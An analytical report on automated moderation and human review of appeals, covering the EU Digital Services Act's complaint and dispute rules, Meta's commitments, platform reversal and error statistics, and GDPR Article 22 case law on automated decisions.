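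### Human review within two hours

In October 2026 Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, according to Wallace. The campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had complained to the court that Meta was restricting his posts. The court had ordered equal treatment for both presidential candidates and threatened to fine Meta 500,000 reais (roughly $98,000) for each day it failed to comply. Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors argued that Meta had still not fully complied with the court's rulings.

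The same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually frequent activity, then said the next day that its automated protections had reacted wrongly to a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts in rapid bursts. Meta described the system responsible as network security. That system may be separate from the content tools in Meta's tests, in which case even perfect content review would not have prevented the suspension.

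A two-hour deadline is feasible for the advertising accounts of two campaigns. Extending it to every banned user would require far more reviewers, and spammers would use the service too. Meta could extend it first to users banned for a single violation, because the Board considered human review especially important in those cases and the owner may have had no earlier warning.

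## The Digital Services Act's rules on complaints to platforms

The European Union already requires most platforms to involve people when a user contests a ban, though it sets no two-hour deadline. The Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) covers online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its complaint rules follow the design "machine decides, human hears appeals". Software may remove a post or close an account by itself, but it may not decide the resulting complaint alone.

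Suppose a bakery in Ghent posts a photo of a loaf made with hemp flour. A large social network's software wrongly classifies the post as a drug sale, removes it and suspends the bakery's account.

### The statement of reasons

Under Article 17, the platform must send the bakery a statement of reasons no later than the day the suspension starts. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, name the law or term of service that the bakery supposedly broke, explain why the post broke it, and list the ways to contest the decision. If software found the post or made the decision, the statement must mention that. The article does not require a person to look at the post before the platform acts. The same duty applies to milder measures, such as ranking a post lower or cutting off advertising income.

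Article 17 requires the platform's explanation to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and good enough for the user to contest the decision. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that this standard has no benchmark, so platforms decide how much detail is enough. In a complaint about Instagram, the German civil rights group GFF argues that standardised responses are too vague to satisfy Article 17. Camille Hanson, whose business is in Portugal, never learned which of her posts was the problem. If press accounts of her case are complete, Meta's notice to her probably did not meet the standard.

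Ranucci and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that more than 99.8% of the statements in the EU's public database rely on the platform's own terms rather than the law. A company that relies on its terms doesn't have to work out which country's law applies, but it is usually interpreting a rule it wrote itself. Some of the vagueness in the database may come from the form that platforms fill in. Ranucci and colleagues show that the form's catch-all category for "other" violations includes nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories. A platform can therefore choose the vague label without misreporting anything.

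The platform does not have to send a statement of reasons to users whose contact details it lacks, or for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", meaning spam from bots, fake accounts and the like. If software mistakes a user's posts for spam, the user is still entitled to a statement, but the platform will probably not send one because it believes the exception applies.

### The internal complaint

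Article 20 gives the bakery at least six months to complain to the platform, online and free of charge, without having to cite any law. The platform must handle the complaint diligently and without undue delay, give reasons for its decision, and mention the independent bodies that can hear the dispute next. The article sets no deadline in days, and it doesn't require the platform to restore the account in the meantime. If the bakery takes its orders through the page, it loses them while the complaint is pending, even if it wins.

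The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that the post was lawful and within the terms, or if it shows that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". The wording about conduct could help the owners of hijacked accounts. An owner in the EU in Athenia Rodney's position could reply that the conduct was someone else's.

People who report posts can also complain. If a competitor reports the hemp loaf and the platform leaves it up, the competitor has the same six months to complain and the same right to a reasoned answer. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* stresses that the right belongs to both sides. The amount of human checking under the Act therefore depends on the stage a case has reached, not on whether the platform removed the post or kept it.

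The right covers only decisions that a platform bases on what a user posted or on a report about someone's post. When a stranger took over an Instagram account through Meta's recovery tool, Meta had made no decision about the owner's posts, so the owner appears to have no right to complain under Article 20. The owner could still use the point of contact that Article 12 requires every service to provide. It must "not solely rely on automated tools", but the person who answers need not have the power to restore an account.

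Article 20 also applies only to online platforms, which spread users' material to the public. A private email account, like the one Google blocked in The Irish Times columnist's case, is probably outside it. Lawmakers exempted small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, to spare them a disproportionate burden. The exemption lasts for a year after a company outgrows these limits, but it never applies to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 17 has no such exemption, so someone banned from a small forum is entitled to an explanation but has no right under the Act to make the forum reconsider.

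### What "supervision" could mean

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. A platform could organise the work in several ways and claim to comply.

An employee could read the bakery's complaint, look at the photo and decide, which satisfies the article on any reading. Software could instead recommend a rejection, which an employee approves with a click. This also formally complies, but an employee who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour has no real influence on the decisions. The phrase "appropriately qualified" concerns the employee's skills, and the article doesn't mention how much time or information the employee needs.

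The platform could involve people even less. Software might close the complaints it can classify with high confidence and pass only the rest to staff. Or it might decide every complaint while an employee checks one in a hundred afterwards and reports any faults, which would give the bakery a 1% chance of having a person look at its complaint.

A platform that reviews only a sample of its decisions can reasonably argue that it supervises them. A supervisor doesn't have to do all the work, and lawmakers could have required a person to decide each complaint. The Act's preamble also supports this argument, because it describes complaint *systems*, rather than individual decisions, as "subject to human review where automated means are used".

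The ban on solely automated decisions is harder for the platform to get around. If an employee checks one complaint in a hundred, software alone has decided the other 99. The article refers to "the decisions", meaning the reasoned answers the platform must send to each complainant, so the more natural reading is that a person must take some part in every answer. The preamble can guide a court's interpretation of an article but cannot override it. Still, no court or regulator appears to have settled the question.

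The obvious objection to the stricter reading is its cost. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. If 1% of those decisions led to a complaint and a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 525,000 hours, or some 600 full-time employees across the eight platforms. If 10% led to a complaint, it would take some 6,000 employees. YouTube alone reported about 6,000 moderators whose work does not depend on language. Having people read every complaint would therefore be expensive but probably feasible, although five minutes may be too short to examine an account's history.

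### People who complain too often

A free complaint system is open to abuse, so Article 23 requires platforms to stop handling complaints, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. The same applies to people who frequently file manifestly unfounded reports. According to the preamble in the Council of the European Union's text, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. The bakery's complaint would not meet that definition even if it failed, because someone has to look at the photo and know what hemp flour is to judge it.

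When deciding on a suspension, the platform must consider each complainant individually, including how many baseless complaints the person filed, what share of their submissions these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering the share protects an agency that manages hundreds of pages and files many complaints, most of them justified. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms, with examples, and publish the number of suspensions.

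These safeguards depend on the platform's own records. If software wrongly rejects the bakery's complaints about three different posts, and the platform counts each rejection as evidence of misuse, the bakery could lose access to the complaint system because of the platform's errors. The definition of "manifestly unfounded" doesn't allow the platform to treat every rejected complaint as misuse, since a complaint can fail without being absurd. But Article 23, unlike Article 20(6), doesn't expressly require a person to take part in the decision to suspend a complainant.

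The article also requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The preamble leaves platforms free to be stricter about serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. The Act therefore does not rule out Meta's practice of banning an account for a single egregious violation, though the banned user can still complain.

### The Commission's case against Meta

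The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, its main objection was that users appeared unable to explain why they disagreed or to supply evidence. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, gives the example of someone who could not attach a document to prove that a Facebook page was theirs.

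Article 20 requires a complaint system that helps users submit precise and well-supported complaints. The platform's duty to reverse a mistake also depends on the grounds given in the complaint, and a complaint made only by pressing a button gives none.

Commission officials said they had received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, according to heise online, and one official mentioned the difficulty of appealing when Meta blocks a Facebook page. The Irish regulator, which works with the Commission because Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, had passed on dozens of complaints. The Commission also found that unnecessary steps and misleading design on Meta's platforms made it too hard to report illegal content. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools. If the Commission had confirmed its findings, it could have fined Meta up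 to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Meta instead offered to change its systems. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes the changes. Users who complain will get a text box for their explanation and be able to attach up to three files. People who report illegal content will reach the form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation.

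These were the first commitments the Commission had accepted from Meta under the Act. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the law's purpose as "a change in design and behaviour".

The text box and the files could matter because they let users add new evidence. The bakery could attach its flour supplier's invoice, and the owner of a hijacked account could attach the warning about a strange login. This would partly answer the Oversight Board's objection to repeating an automated review with the same inputs.

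Critics doubt that this is enough. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship and documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. She told Ströbele Romero that account holders said their attempts to get redress under the Act had largely failed. Her sample is self-selected, so it doesn't show how often complaints fail. Dimitratou also asked who will examine the evidence that users attach, and what part automation will play. She called on the Commission to press Meta for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

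The commitments, as the Commission and the press describe them, do not address her point, because they change what a user can submit without specifying who or what reads it. Meta could have a language model read every explanation and file and still keep these commitments, but it would have to defend that practice under Article 20(6), which continues to apply.

The Commission closed these two parts of its investigation when it accepted the commitments. It told Ströbele Romero that this was not a finding that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. The rest of the investigation concerns misleading advertising, disinformation, the visibility of political posts and a tool for monitoring elections. The Commission therefore has no open case about Meta's moderation or complaint handling, and would have to start one to test what "supervision"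 means. A user could also raise the question in a national court, which the Act allows at every stage.

### What platforms disclose about automation

Platforms disclose their use of automation in a public database and in regular reports. Each statement of reasons they send to the database has a label showing how far the decision was automated, and the reports give totals. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports of eight platforms with the database and found substantial inconsistencies at all of them. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow a common EU template.

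Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but labelled none of their roughly 237 million database entries as fully automated. Pinterest labelled almost all its decisions as partly automated, but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because it acted on almost all the posts on the day they appeared. TikTok's reporting on automation was more consistent.

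The table compares the database labels with the error rates the same companies reported for their software. *Precision* is the share of the software's removals that were correct, and *recall* is the share of all violations the software caught.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | None fully automated | 97% | 73% |
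| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | 96% | 93% |
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | 98% | 94% |
| X | Almost all manual | 100% | 99% |

The companies may define "fully automated" differently. One might call a decision partly automated because an employee wrote the rule that the software applied, while another would call the same decision fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues could not determine what caused the discrepancies or which of the two sources was more accurate, and they recommend clearer definitions. The ambiguity could also affect complaints, because a company that does not regard its software's bans as fully automated may take the same view when the software rejects an appeal.

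Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, despite missing almost half of all violations. Both figures can be correct, because violations are rare. Suppose 100 posts in a million break a rule, and the software removes 54 posts, 52 of them correctly. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%. It has made 50 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.995%, which rounds to 100%. Accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to whether the software was right to remove people's posts.

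Precision is more useful to them. Facebook reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If 4% of them were wrong, Facebook made nearly seven million mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 96% may not apply to every kind of action. About three-quarters of Facebook's database entries concern accounts rather than posts, and many of those accounts were probably fake.

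Some of the reported figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap more likely to come from how the figures were calculated than from how well the software performed. The Act also requires the largest platforms to break these figures down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Without figures by language, outsiders cannot check whether software makes more mistakes in, say, Maltese than in English.

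All these error rates concern moderation rather than the handling of complaints. Article 15 requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, what they decided, the median time they took and how often they reversed their decisions. It doesn't require them to publish how many complaints a person read, or how long the reading took. A regulator enforcing Article 20(6) would have to obtain those figures from the company.

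## Out-of-court appeals and what reversal numbers show

If the social network turns down the bakery in Ghent, the bakery can take its case to an outside body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. National regulators certify these bodies. The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, on its page *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, lists expertise and financial independence from platforms and users among the conditions for certification. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine bodies in eight countries. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and compliance advice.

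### How Article 21 works

The user chooses the body and usually pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees, according to the European Commission. Users who lose don't have to repay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, from the Czech regulator CTU, gives the time limit as 90 days, or 180 in complex cases.

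The bakery risks little by trying, but the decision does not bind the platform, so the bakery may not gain much. Both sides only have to engage with the body in good faith. The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, even lets a platform refuse to engage if an earlier dispute over the same material and grounds has ended. A user who wants an enforceable order has to go to court.

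Each body also chooses which disputes it takes. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe judges whether Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms have followed their own policies. It does not decide whether a post is illegal, so HateAid (2025), a German group that supports targets of online abuse, sent it only two cases.

Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. An EU user banned over such material after being hacked, as Athenia Rodney was, would be ineligible on both grounds. Hungary's dispute body, OPVT, has also rejected cases about accounts suspended after hacking, because it could not identify a separate decision to review.

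### What the dispute bodies decided

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions, after 65 days on average. Its staff had seen the disputed material in 2,907 of these cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform had not supplied the material, so Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default.

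Users won 88% of all decisions, including defaults. That figure mostly reflects how often platforms failed to send material, so the 59% is a better guide to how platforms' decisions fared on review. That rate also varies by type of dispute.

| Dispute about | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the material | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
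| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

About half of the cases staff examined concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up. Three civil society organisations together submitted more than 1,000 of the examined cases. The 59% figure therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how platforms handle reports of hate speech, but very little about bans.

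The system works worst for bans. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The 35% in the table comes from the few cases in which they sent the content. They may have been more willing to send it when it supported the ban, which would make the rate too low. The other users won by default, but nobody outside the platform had examined their bans, and many wrote to Appeals Centre Europe in frustration.

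A YouTube spokesperson said the company had withheld material from Appeals Centre Europe because the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia (2025). The two have since reached a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first items.

User Rights has had similar problems. It received 8,749 cases in its 2025 reporting period and found 4,281 of them inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. In cases where it expected the platform to supply restricted content, it had to decide 66% with information missing. Some of this is due to technical problems. RTR, the Austrian body, reported that a platform's complex onboarding process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

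Some disputes end before the body rules. User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation to the platform, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then reversed its decision. At CEAH, a smaller body, this happened in 16 of 165 cases. A platform that corrects a decision after reading the user's explanation could presumably have done so during its own complaint procedure.

### How often platforms comply

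User Rights asks platforms what they did after each decision. Overall, 64.9% of cases ended in line with its view, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. Eder and colleagues also report that complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta's platforms.

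Appeals Centre Europe lacks consistent data on whether platforms comply with its decisions. Among the disputes from the three civil society organisations, it knows of only a handful in which they did. Individual users have had some success. A Czech photographer filed a dispute in December 2025 over an artistic nude that Facebook had removed, although the picture was blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

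For a business that sells through its page, three months is a long time to wait even for a successful appeal. If the platform ignores the decision, the business has a favourable opinion but still has to pay to go to court.

### Reversal rates inside the platforms

Far more users complain to the platform itself, under the internal procedure of Article 20. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The Facebook rows below come from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), with percentages calculated from its totals.

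| Service | Period | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All platforms | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms that disclosed outcomes | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | July–December 2025 | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | July–December 2025 | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| Facebook, removed posts | January–June 2025 | 2.25 million | 35% |
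| Facebook, closed accounts | January–June 2025 | 3.8 million | 23% |

The figures for late 2025 are approximate, because many come from the reports in which Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a newer round of reports from August 2026.

Facebook's reversal rate varied widely with the accusation. Among posts whose owners complained about the removal, Meta restored 55% of those removed for nudity, 46% (25,689 posts) of those removed for child sexual exploitation, and 12% of those removed for hateful conduct. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation. The figures are for posts rather than accounts, but they make the commenters' stories more believable.

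Meta also reported that it took a median of 0.9 hours (54 minutes) to decide a complaint from an account owner or the author of a post on Facebook or Instagram. That speed is consistent with software, hurried staff or a mix of both.

Few of these complaints go on to an out-of-court body. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. Default decisions probably also explain much of the high rate, given how much they raise the totals at Appeals Centre Europe.

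### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate, which Maynard calls the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate", is not a close measure of the error rate because it covers only removals that were appealed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, the owners of 50,000 appeal, and the platform restores 20,000. The reversal rate is 20,000 out of 50,000, or 40%, but the error rate is the share of all 1,000,000 removals that were wrong.

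Take the appeal results as correct. Then 20,000 removals were wrong and 30,000 were right, and nobody has checked the other 950,000. If all of those were right, the error rate is 2%. If all of them were wrong, there were 970,000 errors and the rate is 97%. With *D* removals, *A* appeals and *R* reversals, the limits are:

*R* / *D* ≤ error rate ≤ (*R* + *D* − *A*) / *D*

The true error rate is probably much closer to 2%, because people who are sure the platform made a mistake have the most reason to appeal. But some of them don't appeal because they miss the notice, don't care about an old post or assume that appealing is pointless. Spammers lower the reversal rate. If they filed another 50,000 hopeless appeals against their own removals, the rate would drop from 40% to 20% even though the original decisions hadn't changed.

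Checking a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed narrows the range quickly. If reviewers re-examined 1,000 of them and found 30 mistakes, that would suggest about 28,500 mistakes among the 950,000, and an overall error rate just under 5%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the rate would be roughly 4% to 6%, if the reviewers judged correctly.

Facebook's totals for early 2025 leave ranges almost as wide as the invented totals do, about 3% to 94% for removed posts and 0.8% to 97% for closed accounts. Even these limits are rough because, as Meta notes, some complaints and restorations relate to actions from earlier periods.

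The same caution applies to comparisons between languages. Meta reported that it later restored 24.7% of the Maltese Facebook posts that software had acted on, compared with 10.7% of those in English and 5.9% of those in Slovenian. The software may be worse at Maltese, but Maltese speakers may also complain more often, or Meta's reviewers may be more willing to restore their posts.

### A minimum number of mistakes

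In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), propose using appeals only to set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, meaning those contrary to the platform's own policy. They take a narrow slice of moderation, such as one policy area in one country and language over a fixed period. Within that slice, *D* is the number of automated removals, *R* is the number reversed on appeal, and *F* is the unknown number of wrongful removals.

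The argument assumes that each reversal belongs to a removal in the slice and that the platform counts no removal twice. It also assumes that the second review uses the same evidence, policy and standard as the first, and that the reviewer is competent, so a reversal means the removal was a mistake. The reversed removals are then a subset of the wrongful ones, so *R* ≤ *F*.

Platforms also restore posts by accident or out of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a share *ε* of the reversals be something other than an admission of error, which lowers the minimum to (1 − *ε*)*R*. If a platform has promised in advance to keep its error rate at or below *b*, it has broken that promise whenever:

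(1 − *ε*)*R* / *D* > *b*

In one illustration, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 of them, thereby conceding an error rate of 4.7%. If its own limit is 3%, it can deny exceeding that limit only by arguing that more than 36.2% of its reversals were not genuine corrections of errors. In the earlier example, with 20,000 reversals and a 1% limit, the platform would have to argue this about at least half of its reversals.

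The minimum holds no matter who appeals or how few people do, though low participation makes it less informative. The platform also doesn't have to wait for the last appeal. In the illustration, slightly more than 30,000 reversals are enough to exceed the 3% limit.

User reports give a similar minimum for the violations a platform missed. If the platform removes 1,000,000 violating posts itself and later concedes that another 140,000 reported posts were violations, it caught at most about 88% of violations on its own, even if few users reported posts.

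Many platforms also audit a random sample of removals. Agarwal and colleagues first tried comparing the audit results with the number of reversals and found that this does not work. Suppose an audit puts the number of wrongful removals at no more than 50,000, with 97.5% confidence. Reversals can exceed 50,000 only if wrongful removals do too, and with a sound audit that happens at most 2.5% of the time. Reversals above the limit therefore suggest a faulty audit or mismatched records. If moderation gets worse and the audit correctly picks that up, the audit's upper limit rises as well, so reversals still don't exceed it.

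### What the method cannot detect

Agarwal and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, with no tests on real records. They also acknowledge that the second review is not independent, since it shares the platform's policy, training and tools. If the software and the reviewers both classify hemp flour as a drug, the reviewers will uphold the removal of the bakery's photo, and the auditors may well agree. This shared mistake lowers the reversal count and raises the audited precision, so a low count is not evidence of good moderation.

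For the same reason, the 97% in the earlier example is less secure than the 2%. It depends on the assumption that all 30,000 rejected appeals were rightly rejected. Without that assumption, the upper limit is 100%. Agarwal and colleagues cite the Commission's figure that outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025 as evidence that platforms sometimes uphold decisions they should reverse. The 52% cannot be used to correct the limit because the cases are few and self-selected.

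New evidence also makes reversals harder to interpret. If the bakery attaches its supplier's invoice and wins, the reviewer has decided on facts the software never had, so the reversal doesn't count toward the minimum. Under its commitments to the Commission, Meta will let users add explanations and files. That should help people with a good case, but it will make Meta's reversal count harder to use this way unless the company records which reversals depended on new evidence.

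The method also needs an accuracy target to test against. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their software was, but it does not require them to set a target beforehand, and it does not define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that it did not overturn, in which case rejecting more appeals would improve the score. Meta's report for early 2025 came close to this. Its indicator of accuracy was an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta warned that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

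Facebook's precision of 96% for the second half of 2025 implies an error rate of about 4%. In the first half of the year, Meta restored posts after complaints equal to 3.3% of the number it removed. If the error rate was also about 4% in that period, more than four-fifths of the people whose posts were wrongly removed must have complained and won. Yet owners complained about fewer than one removal in ten. People with a good case are more likely to complain, but probably not that much more likely, so the true error rate for posts may be well above 4%. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and some restorations were not admissions of error.

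### When nobody hears the appeal

An organisation that stops hearing appeals loses this evidence. If the platform with 1,000,000 removals and 50,000 appeals used software to reject 45,000 of those appeals automatically, staff would hear only 5,000. If they still reversed 40%, the number of reversals would fall from 20,000 to 2,000 and the minimum error rate from 2% to 0.2%, even though the original removals were no more accurate. Assuming the automatically rejected appeals were as strong as the rest, 18,000 people who would have got their posts back would not. If software rejected all 50,000 appeals, there would be no reversals, and the minimum error rate would fall to zero.

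Agarwal and colleagues warn that a falling reversal count always needs an explanation and is never by itself an improvement. A manager who sees only the count could easily mistake the drop for an improvement and automate still more appeals because so few succeed.

Blocking complainants has the same effect, because a suspended user who is later harmed by a real mistake cannot file the complaint that would get it reversed. According to Maynard, in the second half of 2025 YouTube suspended people from its complaint system 1.5 million times for manifestly unfounded complaints, and reversed only 9.6% of the complaints it decided. Most of those suspensions may have been justified, since spammers file complaints in bulk.

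False grants may never enter appeal data, even when an organisation hears every appeal. The strangers who obtained reset links to other people's Instagram accounts had no reason to complain. The owners did, but Meta had made no decision against them that they could appeal. Mistakes in leaving posts up are easier to detect, because other people can see the posts and object. Facebook received 1.9 million complaints in early 2025 from people who disagreed with its response to a post they had reported, and it removed 190,252 posts as a result. Nobody outside the company watches password resets, so to find out how often it gives accounts to the wrong people, a platform has to check other records, such as reports of hacked accounts that arrive soon after a reset.

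## GDPR Article 22 and the right to human intervention

The owners who lost Instagram accounts through Meta's recovery tool had no grounds for complaint under the Digital Services Act, because Meta had made no decision about their posts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is broader. Since 2018 it has applied to almost every organisation that uses personal data in the EU, including banks, employers, insurers and email providers. Article 22 limits which decisions these organisations may leave entirely to software.

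Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Much of this wording has needed interpretation. One difficulty is determining who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

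### When a score is a decision

A lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, supplied a poor assessment of the applicant. The applicant asked SCHUFA to provide the data behind the assessment and erase allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not made any decision, since it only sent the score to the lender.

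In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to offer, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time, although a good score did not guarantee a loan. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender made the final choice but could not explain the score, while the agency could explain it but would not have had to.

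After this ruling, Article 22 may still apply even if a bank clerk signs the refusal letter. The Court also seriously doubted whether Germany's provision on credit scoring was compatible with the GDPR.

The ruling does not settle how strong the reliance must be. If a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores, the score has in effect determined the outcome. If it refuses 120 and can explain why it accepted the other 80, the score looks more like one factor among several. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by reporting that most of its customers considered the score important but rarely decisive on its own. That doesn't fully address the ruling, because a lender can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone.

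### A person who only confirms

An organisation can also argue that its own staff took the decision. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines under which the organisation must show that the staff member's involvement was more than a token gesture. That person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

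The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same standard in April 2023, in three judgments about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It maintained that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team had investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no real chance to give their side before the decision.

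The judgment was based on what Uber could prove, so it does not establish that the team never investigated anything. It still helps people challenging a decision, who cannot see how the company reached it. An employer that relies on human review now has good reason to keep evidence of who looked at a case, what they saw and whether they ever disagreed with the software.

The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers more about the decisions, but this did not itself restore their accounts. A court later set penalties of about €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied. In the related cases, the appeal court required Uber to explain how its software allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles. Software that allocates every ride can determine a driver's income, even though a single ride is worth little.

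### How serious the effect must be

Legal effects are fairly easy to identify. The regulators' guidelines list the cancellation of a contract, a decision on housing benefit and a refusal to admit someone to a country. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. Under the guidelines, they depend on how far a decision changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

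A social media ban can fall under Article 22. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, discovered that X had made his account hard to find after he posted about a proposed EU law against child abuse material. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court treated that restriction as an automated decision under Article 22, partly because he used the account professionally. Camille Hanson, whose business accounts had nearly a million followers, would have at least as strong a case if software alone banned them. Someone who loses an account with 50 followers would find it harder to show a significant effect, even if the account held years of family photographs.

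Article 22 might also help the Irish Times columnist whose Gmail account Google blocked. The Digital Services Act's complaint rules probably don't cover private email, but the GDPR does. The columnist would have to show that losing the account was serious enough for Article 22 to apply, which seems plausible for someone whose bank, employer and doctor write to that address.

### The three exceptions

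Software may take a significant decision alone in three situations.

The first exception applies when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The regulators interpret "necessary" strictly. Automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose effectively, even if automation is cheaper. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to filter out the obviously unsuitable ones. A landlord with six applicants would struggle to make the same argument.

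EU or national law can also authorise the decision, provided that the law includes suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly depend on this exception, so the protection people get varies by country.

Finally, the person can give explicit consent. Consent has to be freely given, so a company that offers no alternative to its software may not have valid consent. Employees and job applicants are rarely in a good position to refuse.

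An organisation may use sensitive information, such as data about health or religion, in these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In either case, it must protect the person's interests.

### What human intervention includes

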